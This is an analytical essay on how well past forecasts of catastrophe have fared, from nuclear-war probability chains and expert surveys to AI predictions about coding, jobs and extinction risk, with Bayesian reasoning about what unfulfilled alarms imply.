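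On October 8 the physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, published a chain of probabilities for a major war between the United States and Russia. Tegmark (2022), in *Why I think there's a one-in-six chance*, thought that neither side would accept outright defeat. Putin would risk prison or death if he lost, and the West would not let him keep everything he had annexed. The fighting would therefore probably end either in some compromise or in Russian use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and he gave the second outcome 30%. If it happened, he saw an 80% chance that NATO would attack Russian forces with conventional weapons. If NATO did that, he saw a 70% chance of escalation to all-out nuclear war. This gives

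0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168

or about one in six.

Commenters disputed the first number, 30%. One listed dictators who had started wars, failed to win them and stayed in power, including Saddam Hussein after both the Iran-Iraq War and the Gulf War. The commenter guessed that Putin would run a 20% risk of losing office if he backed down, and perhaps a 50% risk if he started a nuclear war with NATO. Tegmark replied that Argentina's military government had fallen after losing the Falklands War, but said he would consider lowering his number.

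Days earlier, Samotsvety had published a chain of its own, allowing up to a year for each step.

| Step | Tegmark | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 30% | 16% |
| If so, nuclear war spreads | 56% | 9.6% |
| Both | 17% | 1.6% |

The overall estimates differ tenfold, and most of the gap comes from the second step. The gap is wider than the table suggests, because Samotsvety counted any nuclear conflict outside Ukraine while Tegmark meant all-out war. Tegmark said the history of nuclear close calls had convinced him that both governments were worse at calming a crisis than at escalating one, although they avoided nuclear war in all of those close calls.

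Events have tested only the first step. Russia gave up the city of Kherson six weeks after claiming it as Russian territory, and in August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's own Kursk region. Russia used no nuclear weapon either time. Both events were close to the circumstances that worried Tegmark, so they are stronger evidence against his 30% than the passage of time alone. His one-in-six estimate had no end date, but he wrote of an "imminent" war, which suggests he meant months rather than decades. Samotsvety's 16% for one year has a Brier score of 0.03.

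Samotsvety's averages also combine very different estimates. The seven forecasters put the chance of Russian nuclear use within a year at anywhere from 0.5% to 42%. When asked directly about a nuclear strike on London in October, they gave an average of 0.066%, three times what their own chain of estimates implied for a longer period. One forecaster was reluctant to give a low estimate after the surprise in February, which may have raised some of the October numbers.

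### Tournaments and surveys since then

Later forecasters mostly answered questions with clear deadlines. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked about the chance of a single nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports a median forecast of 1.5% among superforecasters and 2% among nuclear experts, though only four nuclear experts answered. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, which asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people before 2045. An older poll, PS21 (2015), asked 50 security experts about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War.

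| Forecast | Event | Probability | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 29% | 2047 | Open |
| Lugar | Nuclear attack anywhere | 20% | 2015 | Did not happen |
| PS21 | Nuclear conflict killing over 80 million | 6.8% | 2040 | Open |
| Samotsvety | Russian nuclear use in Ukraine | 16% | October 2023 | Did not happen |
| Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear experts | Nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 | 2% | End of 2024 | Did not happen |
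| The same experts | The same event | 4.5% | End of 2030 | Open |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 5% | 2045 | Open |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same event | 1% | 2045 | Open |

If the probabilities in the three forecasts that have come due were correct and the events were independent, the chance that none of them would happen was 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.98, or about 66%. The experts in the table may have exaggerated the danger, but this record is not enough to show that they did.

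Williams and colleagues also asked about events that would raise the danger, and these forecasts will be easier to check. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk of catastrophe, and a 25% chance that Iran would have nuclear weapons by then.

Other surveys report the share of respondents who expect a war, which is easily mistaken for the probability of one. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), 40% of the strategists and foresight specialists surveyed expected a world war within ten years. If every respondent's estimate of the risk had risen from 45% to 55%, the share expecting a war would have gone from 0% to 100%.

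The next edition of that survey shows how changeable and inconsistent such answers are. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of respondents expecting somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell from 48% to 22% in one year. More than 40% still expected a world war, so at least 18% must have expected one in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. And 85% thought more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, much as Lugar's experts had twenty years earlier.

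Public worry about a world war has grown. Politis' *Politico Poll* (2026) reported a 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans and 43% of people in Britain thought a world war was likely by 2031. The British figure was 30% in March 2025. Cyprus Mail's column *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) called the fear premature, because a world war has to involve all the great powers, which has not happened for 80 years.

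Smaller wars, however, have become more common. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey* (2025) reports that the number of armed conflicts is at its highest since the Second World War and that a growing share are between states. The American experts in that survey got at least one warning right. They ranked direct US strikes in Venezuela among their main concerns for 2026, according to the Council's *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment*, and on January 3 of that year American forces struck Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. The experts could already see a military buildup, an advantage that forecasters looking ten or twenty years ahead don't have.

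### How far apart the experts are

Medians such as 5% can hide disagreement among the experts. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops with 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. They read about fictional crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of escalation from each level of violence to the next. The last level was a nuclear attack on an American state.

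For one crisis with China, the participants' estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, all-out nuclear war would be expected after about eleven seconds by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Their fields of expertise didn't explain the differences. In discussion, the participants stressed that nobody could know how a crisis would unfold, but each typically assigned more than 70% of the probability of all-out war to a single path, and they disagreed about which path it was.

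Forecasters usually learn from seeing how their predictions turn out, but nuclear wars are too rare for that. Forecasts of smaller events could help. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, forecasters supplied estimates within 12 hours during the recent crises between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. Forecasts from a few dozen such crises would show who tends to overestimate the chance of further escalation, but not whose estimates of the risk of nuclear war are right.

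### Mueller's century of failed prophecy

Ten days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that alarm about AI is the latest in a long series of false alarms. His examples begin after the First World War, when a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Around the end of the Second World War, the American diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world".

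Mueller's best example is Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential scholars of international relations. In 1979 Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war", a nuclear one, and that he didn't believe anything could prevent it. The Cold War ended within about a decade, with hardly a shot fired between the two sides. Mueller argues that the alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and turned to AI when those threats faded.

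Morgenthau and Grew were plainly wrong, because they claimed certainty. The warning about European civilization was partly right. The next war did come and killed tens of millions of Europeans, so the fear of it was justified. But the warning was wrong about the end of civilization and about poison gas, which armies hardly used on the battlefield.

Mueller also leaves out failed predictions of peace. In 1914 the British journalist H. N. Brailsford wrote that he believed "there will be no more wars among the six Great Powers". The First World War began that summer. Collecting only such examples could make optimism look just as foolish.

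Mueller admits that today's alarmists are more careful than Morgenthau. He jokes that people who see a 10% chance of extinction within a decade can claim to have been "90 percent right" if they are still alive at the end of it. Such forecasts are indeed hard to score. But Morgenthau's failure is little evidence against them, because he predicted that a war would happen, while they think extinction probably won't.

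Mueller thinks people can restrain a dangerous technology once they decide to, and quotes a *New York Times* editorial to that effect. If he is right, people who took the danger of nuclear war seriously helped prevent it. That would be a reason to listen to some warnings, even though the predicted disasters never happened.

### Near misses

Critics of arguments like Mueller's usually reply that the world was lucky. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

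Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about how much near misses should count. Some estimated the chance that each one would have ended in war, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the result depends heavily on judgment. If there were ten serious incidents and each had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was about 40%. If each had a 0.5% chance, it was about 5%. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought the nuclear risk might have been as high as one in a hundred.

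A near miss can also be evidence that the safeguards work. Petrov's job was to check the alarm before anyone acted on it, and he did. The most worrying cases are those in which something nobody had planned prevented a disaster. Arkhipov wasn't part of the submarine's regular crew. He was chief of staff of its four-submarine group and could have sailed on another of the four.

### Is the long peace luck?

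Great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, and historians call this period the long peace. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it reflects a real decline in violence. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the idea in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He modeled wars as starting at random, with many small ones and a few gigantic ones. This process would often produce a quiet stretch like the one since 1945, even if nothing about it ever changed. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before researchers could statistically distinguish it from luck.

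Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård reached a different result in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020). They looked for when the number of battle deaths per war changed, using wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest. The most likely point was 1950, after which wars tended to be less deadly. The two results are compatible, because the data can show a shift in typical wars long before they can show whether the rare, gigantic ones have become less likely.

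Counting only wars between great powers makes the change look clearer. Great powers fought each other in at least seven wars between 1815 and 1945, from the Crimean War to the Second World War, or about one every 19 years. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953, and no two great powers have fought a war since. If such wars still started at random at the old rate, the chance of 73 years without one would be about 2%.

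Something has probably changed, then, and nuclear weapons may be part of the reason. But if fear of nuclear war prevents smaller wars, the world may now have fewer wars but a small chance of a far worse one, and 81 years is too short to measure that chance. The world would have had a 44% chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war if the risk were 1% a year, and a 92% chance if it were 0.1%.

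## Which errors recur in alerts and in their dismissals?

Failed alerts about AI tend to repeat a few mistakes, and so do failed dismissals. People who issue alerts often assume that people already use AI for everything it can do, overestimate the chance that every part of a detailed scenario will come true, generalize from their own jobs, assume that institutions won't respond, or treat a single release as a turning point. People who dismiss alerts often conclude that something won't happen soon because it hasn't happened yet. There is systematic evidence on detailed scenarios, the gap between ability and use, and premature dismissals. The evidence for the other three errors is mostly examples, which show that the errors occur but not how often.

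### Amodei's forecast about code

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* on March 10, 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" and said it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't specify whose code he meant. He expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and whether a design was secure.

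That October, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with, then conceded that it varied between teams. But Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about half of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Including single-use scripts would have brought the share closer to 90%. Redwood Research took Amodei to mean that the prediction had roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months. On that reading, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

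Redwood Research instead expected the 90% mark to take 9 to 15 months, which was much closer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

Outside Anthropic, the answer depends heavily on the measure. The other figures in the table come from an estimate cited in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk, and two reports by DX, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' work: *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* and *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026). GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a pull request is a proposed change to a shared program.

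| Period | Measure | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Python functions by US contributors on GitHub | 29–30% |
| Late 2025 | Merged code at 425 organizations | 22% |
| First half of 2026 | Provably machine-written code in 15 critical infrastructure projects | Under 1% |
| April–June 2026 | Code at more than 500 organizations | 52.7% |
| May 2026 | Merged code at Anthropic | Over 80% |
| November 2026 | Recent public pull requests on GitHub that carry an AI agent's mark | 21% |

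Amodei's prediction was therefore too early even for his own company, and much too early for the industry. DX's customers have invested in measuring their programmers, so they may well use more AI than the average firm.

Heavy use doesn't translate directly into results either. In DX's 2026 report, Reock found that programmers' output rose 37% in a year while the share of their time spent on new features stayed flat. Proposed changes nearly doubled in size and took longer to review. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Amodei also didn't think his forecast implied layoffs. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, he argues that a company whose AI writes 90% of the code usually needs "just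 as many software engineers", and perhaps more.

### Shumer's claims about office jobs

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) extrapolated from programming to employment more broadly. He told people in law, finance, medicine and other office fields that within "one to five years" they would experience what programmers already had. He also repeated Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time. The earliest date in Shumer's range is February 2027, so his claims cannot be judged yet, but there is no sign so far of general displacement.

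US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. The drop is less reassuring than it sounds because the number of people in work also fell slightly. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million. Economists attribute much of this shrinkage to an aging population and lower immigration.

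Companies have attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs nationwide in an ordinary month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the total with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. But layoff figures don't include people whom companies never hired.

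Young workers seem to be losing out in that way. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

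Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Still, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain. The evidence gives Shumer's warning some support for people starting their careers but very little for everyone else, and the 11% fall is far smaller than the predicted half.

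### Generalizing from one's own job

Shumer's main evidence was his own experience at work. He would describe an app to the AI, leave for four hours and come back to a finished product. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a reply that appeared two days after the essay, accepts this but argues that software is a special case. AI can test a program by running it, whereas the quality of a contract review depends on what the client is trying to achieve. It adds that people have been predicting the end of radiologists for nearly a decade, yet there are now more of them. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, also accept Shumer's account of what AI can do but reject his other conclusions.

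Shumer did cite one person outside software, a managing partner at a large law firm who compared AI to having a team of associates, but that is still a tiny sample. Shumer's own way of working was probably unusual even among programmers. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, which write and run code on their own, and found them in 22–29% of projects in February 2026, the month of his essay.

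Anthropic makes a similar leap when it suggests that AI increasingly lets a company match the output of one ten times its size. Its productivity figures come from its own staff, who build the tools and have early access to the best models. These examples don't show that insiders forecast worse than other people. In Todd's comparison of several groups, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most others expected too little.

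### Detailed stories

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations that year. The second event can't be likelier, because it is only one way the first could happen. Yet its average estimate was more than three times as high, 0.47% compared with 0.14%. An invasion gives the governments a reason to break off relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Many later experiments have found the same error, though its size depends on the wording.

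Suppose a scenario has eight steps, each with an 85% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of the whole story is

0.85⁸ = 27%

The steps in a story about AI usually aren't independent, because fast progress makes many of them likelier at once. Suppose there is an 80% chance of fast progress, which makes each step 95% likely, and a 20% chance of slow progress, which makes each step 45% likely. Each step still has an 85% chance overall, but the chance of all eight is

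0.8 × 0.95⁸ + 0.2 × 0.45⁸ = 53%

If the steps always happened together or not at all, the probability of the whole scenario would be 85%. If they made each other less likely, it could be below 27% or even zero. But if each 85% already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the answer is 27% however closely the steps are connected. Readers therefore need to know which kind of probability a scenario's writers mean, and whether the steps are really connected. In *AI 2027*, China's national AI project didn't appear on schedule although Chinese models kept up, so the two were less closely connected than the scenario implied.

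Skeptics can misuse the same arithmetic to make almost anything look impossible. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won, and Silver later wrote that he had "acted like a pundit". A candidate who gets through the early stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should rise. Someone who divides an AI risk into enough steps, without raising the later probabilities to account for the earlier steps having happened, will also get a number close to zero.

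### Institutions that respond

In June 2023 Eric Schmidt said on CNBC that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies weren't protecting people from AI fakes. The following January, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Eighteen days later, US regulators ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls covered AI voices, and they later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. Twenty technology companies also agreed to look for election fakes and label them. In December 2024 Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

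Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, but the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion. They examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world, found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Schmidt underestimated how quickly institutions would react, but he may have been wrong mainly because he overestimated the threat. The case doesn't show that governments would respond as quickly if the danger were harder to recognize or a rich industry opposed the remedy.

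Institutions have almost no role in Shumer's essay, at least in the version Fortune published. He mentions regulation and legal liability as obstacles that "buy time", and all of his advice is for individuals. The AI Futures Project handles this better by stating that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown.

### GPT-2 as a threshold

OpenAI announced the text-writing model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Headlines described an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI then published larger and larger versions, ending with the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had published a copy built with about $50,000 of computing.

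In the headlines, one model marked the line between safe and dangerous AI, although models' ability to write convincing text was improving gradually. OpenAI had been more careful, calling the delay an experiment and saying it wasn't sure the decision was right.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for waiting, since nobody can take back a published model and the delay lasted only nine months. In that time outside researchers tested how believable people found GPT-2's text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI also wanted AI researchers to get used to considering misuse before they had something more dangerous to publish. Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, later delayed Anthropic's first model by about six months because the company wasn't sure it was safe and didn't want to start a race. During that delay OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began.

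When Anthropic restricted Mythos in 2026, it had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI was guessing what people might do with its model, whereas Mythos found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to fix them. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, so it makes sense to ask for evidence of this kind, but that is a poor reason to ignore the evidence about Mythos.

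### "It has not happened yet"

In late 2025 the news site The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade Amodei's forecast about code. Claude gave it an F, called it "wildly off the mark" and estimated that AI wrote only 20–25% of the code that went into production. The forecast had failed, but anyone who concluded that AI-written code would remain a small share of the total was soon proved wrong.

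DX's reports show how quickly such a conclusion can go out of date. In late 2025 the company described its 22% figure as "far below vendor marketing claims" and reported that the time programmers saved with AI had plateaued. On April 1, 2026, *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) put the share at 27.4%. The next quarter's figure was 52.7%, and time savings were growing again. Part of the jump may come from a change of method. The April figure was based on programmers' own estimates, which DX planned to compare with an automatic count, and the July report gives 34% for the quarter that the April figure covered. Reock had seen a reason the figures might not stay steady, because he suspected that most teams hadn't yet adapted to the much better models of late 2025.

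Low numbers can also reflect what researchers can detect. RedMonk's figure of under 1% includes only code that was unmistakably machine-written, and the firm stresses that the true share can only be higher. The figure also comes from established infrastructure projects, while *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were already "ubiquitous" in its sample of new projects.

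A low share may also be growing fast. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, AI's share of commits (saved changes to the code) rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. If the share had kept quadrupling every three months, AI would have been making every commit by September. Amplifying's figure for November, 21% of pull requests, is a different measure, but it suggests that it would have been wrong either to dismiss 6.7% as marginal or to expect the fourfold rise to continue.

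The clearest dated example comes from mathematics. In November 2024 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted that the hardest problems he had seen from the new FrontierMath benchmark would "resist AIs for several years at least". The best score on the benchmark as a whole was about 41% by the end of 2025, and within another year AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. When researchers have put questions fixed in advance to whole groups of forecasters, most have also underestimated progress in mathematics and on many other tests of ability. These group forecasts are far better evidence of a general error than a collection of embarrassing quotations. But the same groups did not consistently underestimate how fast the wider world would change.

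### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that companies must first turn better models into reliable products, and then people and organizations must change how they work, which they do slowly. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, the big gains took around forty years because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. They also note that by 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only a small part of their working hours.

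This argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so better models alone wouldn't be enough to refute it. It fits much of the evidence from 2026, including the stable unemployment rate and the finding that programmers produce more code without spending more of their time on new features.

One objection to using electricity as a guide to AI adoption is that software needs no new buildings. *Agentic Much?* dates most of the spread of coding agents to the eight months from March to October 2025. AI may also help with its own adoption by connecting old systems or training staff. But programmers are best placed to adopt a new programming tool, so other professions will probably take longer.

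The more serious reply is that the most alarming scenarios don't require the whole economy to adopt AI. An intelligence explosion could begin inside one company that uses AI to improve AI, and Anthropic already relies on Claude for most of its code. A single group could also misuse a powerful model before most workplaces had adopted one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research has its own bottlenecks, because systems must learn from real-world experience, and that defenses such as better computer security can limit misuse.

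In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built an AGI able to do essentially everything people can. They also agreed that such an AGI, if companies deployed it soon, would not be normal at all. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen in the next few years, and figures on how quickly offices adopt today's AI can't settle the question.

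## What does a run of unfulfilled alerts show about the next one?

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Critics who make this charge usually mean that earlier false alarms are evidence against the next one. Some also fear that the public will stop listening, a concern that makes sense only if a later warning might be right. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus worries that people who have heard too much alarm about today's AI may ignore the danger when real AGI arrives.

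Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that since the First World War, people in Western countries have expected civilization to die from ever stronger weapons, worldwide radiation, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. When the evidence turned against one mechanism, many of them kept the conclusion and found a new mechanism. In the 1980s, for example, nuclear winter replaced the fading fear of a permanently radioactive planet. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who had predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, helped organize the campaign about nuclear winter. Like Geraci's religious parallels, this pattern makes the number of people alarmed about AI a poor guide to the danger.

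Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. Even if all seven alarms on its list failed, an eighth would still have a meaningful chance of coming true. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord used to estimate how likely this century is to be the hinge of history, puts that chance at (0 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 11%, which is about the same as Hubinger's estimate for AI. Not all seven have clearly failed, either, since nobody has fought the war that was supposed to cause nuclear winter, and global warming is still under way.

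### The coffee argument

Many critics rely on a single example. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, criticized an argument from an online thread that people had once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, so AI would be safe too. He compared this to arguing that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander's more serious point is that the argument works only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody has counted. The neglected dangers include tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. A critic who looks for a false alarm will also always find one, so listeners learn almost nothing new from the example. Alexander admitted that his own side does the same. He had once liked the story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one. Yudkowsky's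 stories about Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi have the same weakness.

Even the fear of coffee had some basis. Kings thought coffeehouses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organize in them before the revolutions in England and France.

This reply refutes the coffee thread's argument but not Palladium's, which rests on a series of cases and an explanation for them. But Palladium counts the warnings of the 1930s as false because civilization survived the Second World War, while Alexander treats the same war as a case where predictions of mass death came true. Palladium's record is therefore good evidence against forecasts that civilization will end, but much weaker evidence against forecasts of enormous disasters.

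### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

People who make the charge seldom name a prediction that failed. Three warnings from 2023 gave no date for a catastrophe: the letter calling for a pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction, and Yudkowsky's Time article calling for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI training. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than humans might be 5 to 20 years away, so his forecast won't be overdue before 2043. The ten-year periods that Coxon and Hubinger gave haven't ended, and Ord's one-in-six estimate covers a century.

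Some advocates asked for strict rules on models that proved harmless. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wanted outside audits for models trained with as little as 10²³ FLOPs, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3 three years earlier. That threshold was too low, but a person can want audits as a precaution without predicting that the models will cause harm.

In 1999, Yudkowsky confidently forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and threaten extinction. That was a false alarm, though not about AI. Many current forecasts put AGI between 2027 and the mid-2030s. If those years pass without it, the charge of raising false alarms will be much harder to answer.

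Critics also exaggerate how often people have predicted the end of the world. On the panel that Roose chaired, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once considered trains, electricity and everything in between "the end of the world". It is hard to find anyone credible who thought trains or electricity would kill everyone, though Victorian doctors did speculate that the shaking of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers were rightly angry when overhead wires electrocuted people. Palladium's history also finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War.

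The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match. In 2008 opponents sued to stop it, claiming it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already examined the idea and agreed, with detailed reasons, that the machine was safe. AI researchers have not reached such an agreement about AI. In the 2022 survey, about half of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

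### What a quiet decade proves

The number of quiet years matters less than how confident the alert was. Suppose you are undecided between two views of some danger. On one view the risk of catastrophe is 10% per decade, on the other it is 0.1%, and you think the two views equally likely. A decade passes and nothing happens. The 10% view gave this a 90% chance and the 0.1% view gave it 99.9%, so the probability of the 10% view becomes

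(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 47%

After a quiet decade, the probability of the alarming view falls only from 50% to about 47%, and your overall estimate of the risk in the next decade falls only from 5.05% to 4.8%. If the alarming view had put the risk at 95%, the same quiet decade would have cut its probability to about 5%.

| Risk per decade on the alarming view | Its probability after 1 quiet decade | After 3 | After 10 |
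|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.01% | Practically zero |

At this rate, it would take more than 280 quiet years to weaken the 10% view as much as one quiet decade weakens the 95% view. People who said doom was nearly certain by a date that has now passed therefore deserve much less trust, while those who gave a 10% risk deserve nearly as much as before.

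The example assumes that the risk is the same in every decade, which few people believe about AI. Most alarmed researchers think the danger comes with superintelligence, so their forecasts depend on both when it will arrive and what it would do. Suppose two people both see a 30% chance of superintelligence within ten years, but one thinks it would almost certainly kill everyone and the other thinks it would almost certainly be harmless. If the ten years pass without superintelligence, both will have overestimated the speed of progress a little, but nobody will have learned which of them is right about the danger. A year without disaster after superintelligence arrived would be evidence on that question.

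### Betting on the end of the world

Mueller complains that people who forecast a 10% risk can never be embarrassed, and he expects that if everyone is still here in a decade, few will notice. He is right about a single forecast. But a forecaster who makes fifty unrelated forecasts at 10% can be embarrassed, as can one who says what should happen before the predicted outcome. Critics can also ask the forecaster to bet.

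In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) and Yudkowsky bet on whether uncontrolled AI would end the world by January 1, 2030. Nobody could collect winnings after extinction, so Caplan, the optimist, paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date.

At first sight the bet implies that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 at 50% or more, since he receives $100 for certain and repays $200 only if people survive. But money received in 2017 can earn interest for thirteen years. If it earns a real rate r each year, he breaks even when the chance of doom is

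p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

At a real interest rate of 2%, p is about 35%. At 5.5%, p is zero, because $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030 anyway. Caplan called the wager mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and another economist, Scott Sumner, asked how it differed from a loan.

Yudkowsky's motives make the odds even harder to interpret. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against a computer beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan had won every bet he had made. Yudkowsky half-jokingly proposed using Caplan's luck to save the world. He warned readers that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part".

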